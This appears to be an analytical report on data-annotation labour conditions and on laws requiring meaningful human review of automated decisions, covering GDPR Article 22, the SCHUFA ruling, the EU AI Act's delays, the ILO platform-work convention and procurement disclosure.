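The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If careful workers each read a licence plate correctly 90% of the time, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. If time pressure reduces each person's accuracy to 80%, the majority will be right only 89.6% of the time. Three rushed people are slightly less accurate than one careful person, so a company that had three people label each plate so they could work faster would gain nothing in quality.

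Piece rates create this pressure without a manager applying it. If the platform pays the same for every plate, a worker who spends 20 seconds on a muddy one instead of 10 halves their hourly pay. At Sama, the pressure comes from targets. Its new system bases each day's target on the team's average performance, which should keep targets realistic, but if people hurry because they fear the bench, the average rises and so does the next target.

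Unclear instructions do more damage than haste because they lead workers to make the same mistake, whereas the formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If the guide doesn't explain how to label a pickup truck with a cover over its bed, all three workers may agree on the wrong label, "van". As with the invented Garage Moreau at the Cour de cassation, the model then learns the mistake, and testing it against the same annotators' labels won't reveal it.

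Penalties for disagreement discourage the workers who might have noticed a gap in the labelling guide. Suppose one of the three workers correctly labels the truck, but the platform rejects her answer and doesn't pay her because the other two said "van". The platform gives her no explanation and no one to write to. Next time, she will probably label it a van as well. The agreement rate goes up, which looks like better quality to the client, and nobody learns that the guide needs another sentence.

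Penalties can make workers more careful. Some Sama workers had to correct rejected tasks without pay, which gave them a strong reason to get the tasks right the first time. But this only works if the check is more reliable than the worker and the worker can find out what was wrong. Sama has confirmed that it doesn't blame workers for errors made by its own annotation software, which is a sensible minimum.

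In police camera systems, harm from bad labels would be hard to trace. One mistyped plate among many thousands will probably change nothing. But if annotators regularly confused two similar characters on one state's plates, the software might misread them too, and officers could stop the wrong driver. The driver would complain to the police, who would ask Flock, and the error might have come from a freelancer whose contract had ended months earlier. A vendor could test how much working conditions matter by giving the same footage to two groups of annotators, paying one by the hour and letting it query the instructions, then comparing both groups' labels with an expert's. Annotation is cheap, so the test would not cost much.

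### Are these bad jobs?

Pay that is low by American standards may still be better than what is available locally, and many people choose this work knowing what it pays. Sama pays above Kenya's legal minimum, as do most of the employers and platforms in the 2026 survey. Rani and Dhir accept that remote tasks can be a crucial source of income for people who face barriers to ordinary jobs. The flexibility also helps people with children at home. Kenya's government regards AI-related jobs as a way to reduce youth unemployment. When work dried up in 2026, the president of the labellers' association hoped to attract new companies.

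This is a good argument against boycotts. The Berkeley commission wanted the city to suspend contracts with any company that uses unregulated contract labour, and if many cities did that, some annotators would lose their income without getting anything better. But it doesn't follow that conditions have to stay as they are. Annotation is probably a small part of what Berkeley pays Flock. If it were 1% of the $200,000, doubling every annotator's pay and passing on the whole cost would add $2,000 to the city's bill. Requiring vendors to pay for all working time would do more for the workers than cancelling the contract.

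Vendors might respond by moving the work to a cheaper country or doing less of it. That risk is greater for a single city than for a large group of buyers, and for tasks anyone can do than for those that need local knowledge. It is also unclear how freely workers accepted terms they couldn't see in advance, as with the Indian annotator who believed she was training to be a data scientist.

Some annotation pays well. AI developers hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult questions and grade a model's answers, at rates closer to what those professions normally earn. The labour studies have mostly missed these professionals because they recruited people who do routine tasks in poorer countries. The large gap between mean and median pay among Indian platform workers suggests that some were already earning several times as much as others in 2022. The president of the Kenyan association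 says that people who work directly for Meta tend to be well paid, and that wages become extremely low when the work is outsourced. If so, pay depends on the number of firms between the client and the worker as well as on the worker's skill.

### Whether AI is replacing the annotators

Current AI models can transcribe a clear licence plate or recognise the make of a car without further training. A company can therefore use a large model to label its images, then train the smaller, cheaper model that runs on its cameras on those labels. People check only the low-confidence labels and a random sample of the rest. With a million images, they might check the 50,000 with the lowest confidence and another 10,000 at random, which is 94% fewer than checking them all.

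Flock was still paying people to type out plates in late 2025, so this change was not complete even for tasks that suit it. The company may have needed help with blurred or dirty plates, or wanted human labels to test its software against. As AI improves, the images left for people will tend to be harder and take longer, so hourly pay will fall if the price per image stays the same. An annotator who sees the model's answer already filled in may accept it without checking, which is the same automation bias that weakens review in a benefits office.

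The evidence from 2026 shows that jobs disappeared, but not why. Meta ended its contract with Sama and withdrew from Kenya, and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs. If they all worked for Sama, that was up to a third of its Kenyan workforce. This doesn't prove that AI took over the work, which may have gone to another country or firm. Nine in ten of the workers who answered WageIndicator's survey during the layoffs were worried about their future, but they would be worried whether the work had been automated or moved elsewhere.

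The kind of work is changing too. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, has moved between photo tagging and writing prompts for language models. Sama now checks and evaluates models as well as labelling images. Neither example involves specialist knowledge like a doctor's or lawyer's, and Mwaura says ordinary employers don't value his experience. If demand shifts to specialists, workers like him will not necessarily get the new work.

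Spending on annotation could therefore grow while most of the jobs disappear. A developer that replaces 100 labellers earning $2 an hour with five specialists earning $50 spends $250 an hour instead of $200, and employs 95 fewer people. Annotation companies' revenue could rise even as more workers in Nairobi are laid off. Measuring how far this has gone would require figures on hours worked, by task and country, but the confidentiality agreements that hide the annotators from Flock's customers also hide those figures.

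## What the law requires of human reviewers and for data workers

Hardly any law requires a company like Flock to tell its customers who labels its footage. Legislators have done more about the officials who review automated decisions. Several laws now call for a person to be involved, but they differ on what that person must be able to do, and none of those discussed here sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

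### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An agency can make such decisions if a law authorises them and protects the people affected. The other exceptions, for contracts and explicit consent, matter more to companies. The article covers decisions made by simple rules as well as by AI, so it would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt in the EU.

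The word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the rule by having an official sign each result and describing the software as advice. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and described the method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also pointed out that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

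According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the refusal because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how the score worked. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

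By this reasoning, the software in Polish job centres was probably making the decisions, since the clerks almost never changed its results. Poland had abolished profiling four years before the ruling.

The ruling is less useful against a system that parliament has approved. Robodebt had no proper legal basis, so it would have failed the test, but Australia's home care rules are legislation. A European country could authorise a similar algorithm if its law included safeguards, including the rights to human intervention and to challenge the result. The court did not specify how much power the person who intervenes must have. If that person has to apply the same criteria as the software, as Australian delegates do, the applicant gains little.

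### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

An Austrian case shows what can satisfy a court that officials are really deciding. The public employment service, AMS, built software that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. People in the lowest group could still use 90–95% of AMS's support measures, but not expensive specialised training. The data protection authority banned the software from January 2021. In *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, recorded the authority's objection that advisers had the last word only under internal guidelines, which did not bind the service. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the court sent the case back for a new decision.

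In September 2025 the lower court ruled for the employment service. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, several arrangements persuaded it:

- Advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing their prospects.
- Their training covered facts the software lacked, such as debts, housing and motivation.
- They could read an explanation of each result and ask a colleague to check it.
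- They were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from a result they thought wrong, and the software could not overwrite their correction.
- Offices tracked how often advisers changed results, so that managers could step in if somebody accepted everything.

These arrangements resemble Allegheny County's more than Poland's, and an agency that copied them would probably get better review than one that only required a signature. But most of them describe what advisers were supposed to do. The data protection authority had cited experts who thought advisers would tend to adopt the software's answer, but the court saw no indication of this, given the guidelines and the monitoring. The share of results that advisers changed during the pilot, which began in late 2018, would have been better evidence than their instructions. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had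 to delete all the data and has abandoned the project, so it may now be too late to find out what that share was. Green criticised the same service for its shifting descriptions of its algorithm.

The SCHUFA test, which asks whether the profiling decisively guides what happens next, remains part of Austrian law. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) restated it in June. The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights campaigners, objects that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states then dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

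### The AI Act's oversight rules, now postponed

The EU's AI Act covers both how companies build AI systems and how agencies use them. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The people overseeing the system must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article explicitly calls automation bias.

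Awareness would have made little difference in Poland, where clerks already distrusted the software. Article 26 is more useful there because it obliges the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A Polish clerk could argue that a few minutes per jobseeker is not enough support. But the Act gives no figure for time or accuracy, so inspectors and courts will have to decide what is adequate.

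These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Shortly beforehand, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready:

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New AI for listed uses, including public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI covered by EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that public authorities already use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |

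An agency that launches a benefits system in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore run it for almost three years before Article 14 applies. Article 22 of the GDPR protects claimants in the meantime, but only if the software effectively makes the decision. The amending regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning.

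The Act's introductory text leaves a longer-lasting gap by excluding software that only carries out rules written by people from the definition of AI. Robodebt's averaging almost certainly falls outside that definition. An agency could escape Article 14 by choosing a cruder method, even if that method made more mistakes.

### Britain, the United States and Australia

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also allows more automation, because the strict limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An agency can automate other important decisions if it tells people and lets them respond, contest the result and have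 a person intervene. A decision on sickness benefit would usually fall under the strict limits because it depends on health data, but a penalty for missing a job centre appointment might not.

Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, written while the bill was before parliament, warned that ministers could use this power to approve reviews by people without the time or training to influence the outcome. Its example is a tool that helps staff at the Department for Work and Pensions decide claims for a sickness benefit. An agent reviews each case, but the department acknowledges in its risk assessment that the review would be less meaningful if agents just accepted the tool's suggestion.

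Computer Weekly also describes a Dutch case that suggests a stricter test, based on what a reviewer knows, which is harder to fake than a signature. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal found no meaningful human input when Uber dismissed drivers, partly because the employees involved did not necessarily know enough to change the result.

Under a 2025 White House memo, M-25-21, AI used by American federal agencies counts as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before using it, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies classed 445 (12%) as high-impact.

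"Principal basis" is close to the SCHUFA test, except that the agency judges whether its own tool qualifies, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The memo does not bind states, so it would not have helped the people whom Michigan's software accused of fraud. It also seems to exclude programs that only follow written rules, such as the software that grants survivors' claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In both cases, claimants could still appeal under ordinary law.

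Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The bill introduced in September 2026 would create one, and a separate bill would restore the override in home care. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to the Privacy Act is due to require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. The change covers rule-based software, so it would have forced the government to disclose that Robodebt was automated. It would not have required a human check, and few people would have read the privacy policy before answering a debt letter.

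### Four ways to test a reviewer

A regulator who wanted to know whether officials really review results could start with the override rate. It is cheap, because the software can record every change, and Austria's employment service collected something like it. The trouble is that very different offices can produce the same figure:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Results the software gets wrong, per 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
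| Wrong results the reviewers override | 20 | 20 |
| Right results they override | 0 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong results that remain | 0 | 180 |

Office A has excellent reviewers, while Office B's reviewers miss nine errors in ten. The same ambiguity affects the SCHUFA test, since a bank or agency may agree with an accurate score because it checked the score rather than deferring to it. A minimum override rate would make matters worse, because reviewers in Office A would have to change correct results to meet it.

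Planting known errors in the ordinary workload directly measures how often reviewers catch mistakes, which the override rate can't. But auditors can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so a test using only misread payslips wouldn't show whether reviewers notice when a model gives too much weight to poverty. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. If auditors use real people's files to avoid this, someone has to withdraw every planted error before it stops a payment.

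Auditing the time spent on each case would have exposed the Philadelphia official who rushed through veterans' claims. It works best for finding reviews that are too short to be genuine. A long review proves much less, because an official can leave a file open over lunch. Some cases also need only two minutes. Auditors should therefore compare officials handling similar cases and check whether they opened the evidence. If managers set a minimum time, staff will keep easy files open until it has passed and have less time for difficult ones.

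Reviewers also need authority to depart from the result, which Australian home care assessors lack. Clerks in Polish job centres had that authority but rarely used it, so authority alone isn't enough. The best legal protection for reviewers is in the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber rather than public services. Staff who oversee automated decisions about workers must have the power to override those decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. A similar rule might have helped the Polish clerks. However, the power to override also lets officials favour people they like or act on prejudice, so somebody has to examine the overrides as well as the approvals.

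These methods work better together. When officials decide a random sample of cases without the software, the agency learns roughly how often the software is wrong, which makes the override rate much easier to interpret.

Caputo's proposal would give agencies a legal reason to do such work. Each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, tests and versions of any AI it uses, and judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. A large enough change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies and require a new public process. This incentive is promising, particularly because suppliers update models so often, but it depends on who writes the audit standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs wrote its own checklist for automated decisions, which missed most of the software's faults.

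Problems found in an audit also have to be fixed. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues for an impartial second review with published deadlines and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. Successful appeals against Robodebt corrected the individual outcome but not the rule.

### What labour law offers an annotator outside Europe

The Platform Work Directive protects data workers too, but only those who work in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees. Platforms must explain important automated decisions and answer a request for review within two weeks, and only a person may decide to close a worker's account. The directive covers a worker in Lyon who outlines swimming pools in photographs of French gardens for an American platform, but not someone doing the same task in Antananarivo.

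| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it help a labeller in the Philippines? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December | No |
| EU due diligence directive | Companies must comply from July 2029 | Possibly, through a very large client |
| ILO Convention 193 | Adopted in June, not yet in force | Mainly if the Philippines ratifies it |

The EU's due diligence directive reaches further geographically, requiring very large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and deal with them. The rights it lists include fair pay for employees and the self-employed. In principle, a company such as Meta would have to find out how its annotation suppliers treat workers in Nairobi.

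But amendments agreed in December 2025 limited the directive to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. They also removed a common European rule on when victims could sue. The directive would not cover Flock, which sells mainly to American police forces. It also would not cover a city council that buys cameras, because it applies to companies. Large firms may pass some of its requirements on to suppliers through contracts, which could benefit labellers.

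The International Labour Organization's new treaty is the only one of the three written for workers worldwide. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. Delegates adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), covers online and local work, whether done by employees or self-employed people. It also covers intermediaries in a subcontracting chain, and countries that allow them must specify which duties fall on the platform and which on the intermediary. This addresses the gaps in responsibility that Fairwork found in outsourced data work.

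The treaty is weaker on pay. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, if there is one, but countries need only "give consideration" to extending this to the self-employed, who include most people on microtask platforms. The treaty may not cover an outsourcing company like Sama at all. It defines a platform as using automated systems to organise or facilitate work, and a firm with offices, managers and fixed-term contracts could argue that it is an ordinary employer.

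Article 15 matters most to someone whose work a platform has rejected. Workers can ask for a written explanation of important automated decisions that harm them, and for a review if the platform withholds money or closes their account. The country must ensure "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that the reviewer must be a person who can hear the worker's side and reverse the decision. Otherwise the same software might reconsider the same data and give the same answer. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' delegation, makes a sensible case, but the text doesn't state this requirement explicitly. Employers' and workers' representatives negotiated the article in private, so little record exists of what they meant.

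The wording leaves another gap because the review covers money "due" to the worker. If a platform's terms let clients reject a label without paying, the platform can reply to the worker who correctly labelled the pickup truck that nothing was due. She would need to argue that the rejection itself was a significant decision about her work. If she succeeded, she would get an explanation but not necessarily the money.

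Where a data worker lives will matter even more. A country that ratifies the treaty must apply it to platforms that operate, and people who work, in its territory. Under the treaty, the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern the worker's terms, but national law or another agreement can provide otherwise. A Filipino labeller with a $20 claim can't realistically sue in California. De Stefano reads the treaty's guarantee of easy access to remedies as a reason for courts to disregard contract clauses that would force her to sue there. That would help if the Philippines ratified the treaty and its courts agreed, but she could still have difficulty collecting the money from a company with no local assets.

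The treaty takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it. Member states have to submit it to their national authorities within twelve months, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, but they don't have to ratify it. In September 2026 unions in Mauritius were pressing their government to ratify it, BWI's *Mauritius* reports. The law firm Littler expects dozens of countries to join, but not the United States, according to its article *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. A government that ratifies the treaty may exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if it faces substantial special problems and explains its reasons. A country that competes for annotation contracts might be tempted to exclude annotators, who would then have no protection under the treaty until the country ended the exclusion.

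### Asking about annotation in public contracts

A public buyer doesn't have to wait for any of these laws. It could ask bidders how many hours people spent labelling data for the product, in which countries, through which subcontractors, and for what pay once unpaid time is included. It could also require yearly figures for the hours spent correcting errors after launch.

Public bodies have asked similar questions about hardware. Electronics Watch, a monitoring organisation for public buyers, provides contract clauses that require suppliers to name the factories that make their computers, so that monitors can talk to the workers. Annotation is harder to monitor because much of it happens in people's homes. But platforms already record who did which task, when, and for what pay, so they could report more than many factories can.

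European buyers can also get information through two existing laws. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how they labelled their data. That documentation is meant for regulators and concerns quality, not wages, but a buyer could ask to see it. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data on a public body's behalf, such as pictures of residents, needs the body's authorisation before passing the data to a subcontractor for annotation. A European city in Berkeley's position could therefore insist on knowing which firms employ the annotators who view its street footage, though not what they earn. A supplier that uses the footage to improve its own product might claim that it no longer acts on the city's behalf, so the contract should settle that point too.

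EU procurement law would limit what disclosure terms can cover, because conditions must relate to what the authority is buying. A city could set terms for the people who label its own footage, but it could not demand that the supplier treat all its workers well everywhere. Disclosure would also be harder to make useful for general-purpose models, because thousands of customers share the same labelling. If a model took a million hours to label and has 5,000 customers, each customer's share is 200 hours, but buyers could not tell from that figure how the annotators lived. They would learn more from the total hours and the lowest rate of pay.

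Suppliers would also claim commercial secrecy, as SCHUFA did over its weights. The ILO treaty requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, although De Stefano argues that this cannot justify withholding what workers and inspectors need. Exact prices may deserve protection, but there seems to be little reason to keep secret how many hours people worked or in which country.

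Correction work should be easier to disclose, because the agency's own staff do much of it. In Britain, central government departments have had to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use since February 2024, and some councils, such as Newcastle, also publish them. Each record could include the hours staff spent checking and correcting results in the past year, and the number of decisions the agency later reversed. But a duty to publish achieves little unless somebody enforces it. About a year after the requirement began, Computer Weekly counted only 47 records from all of central government.
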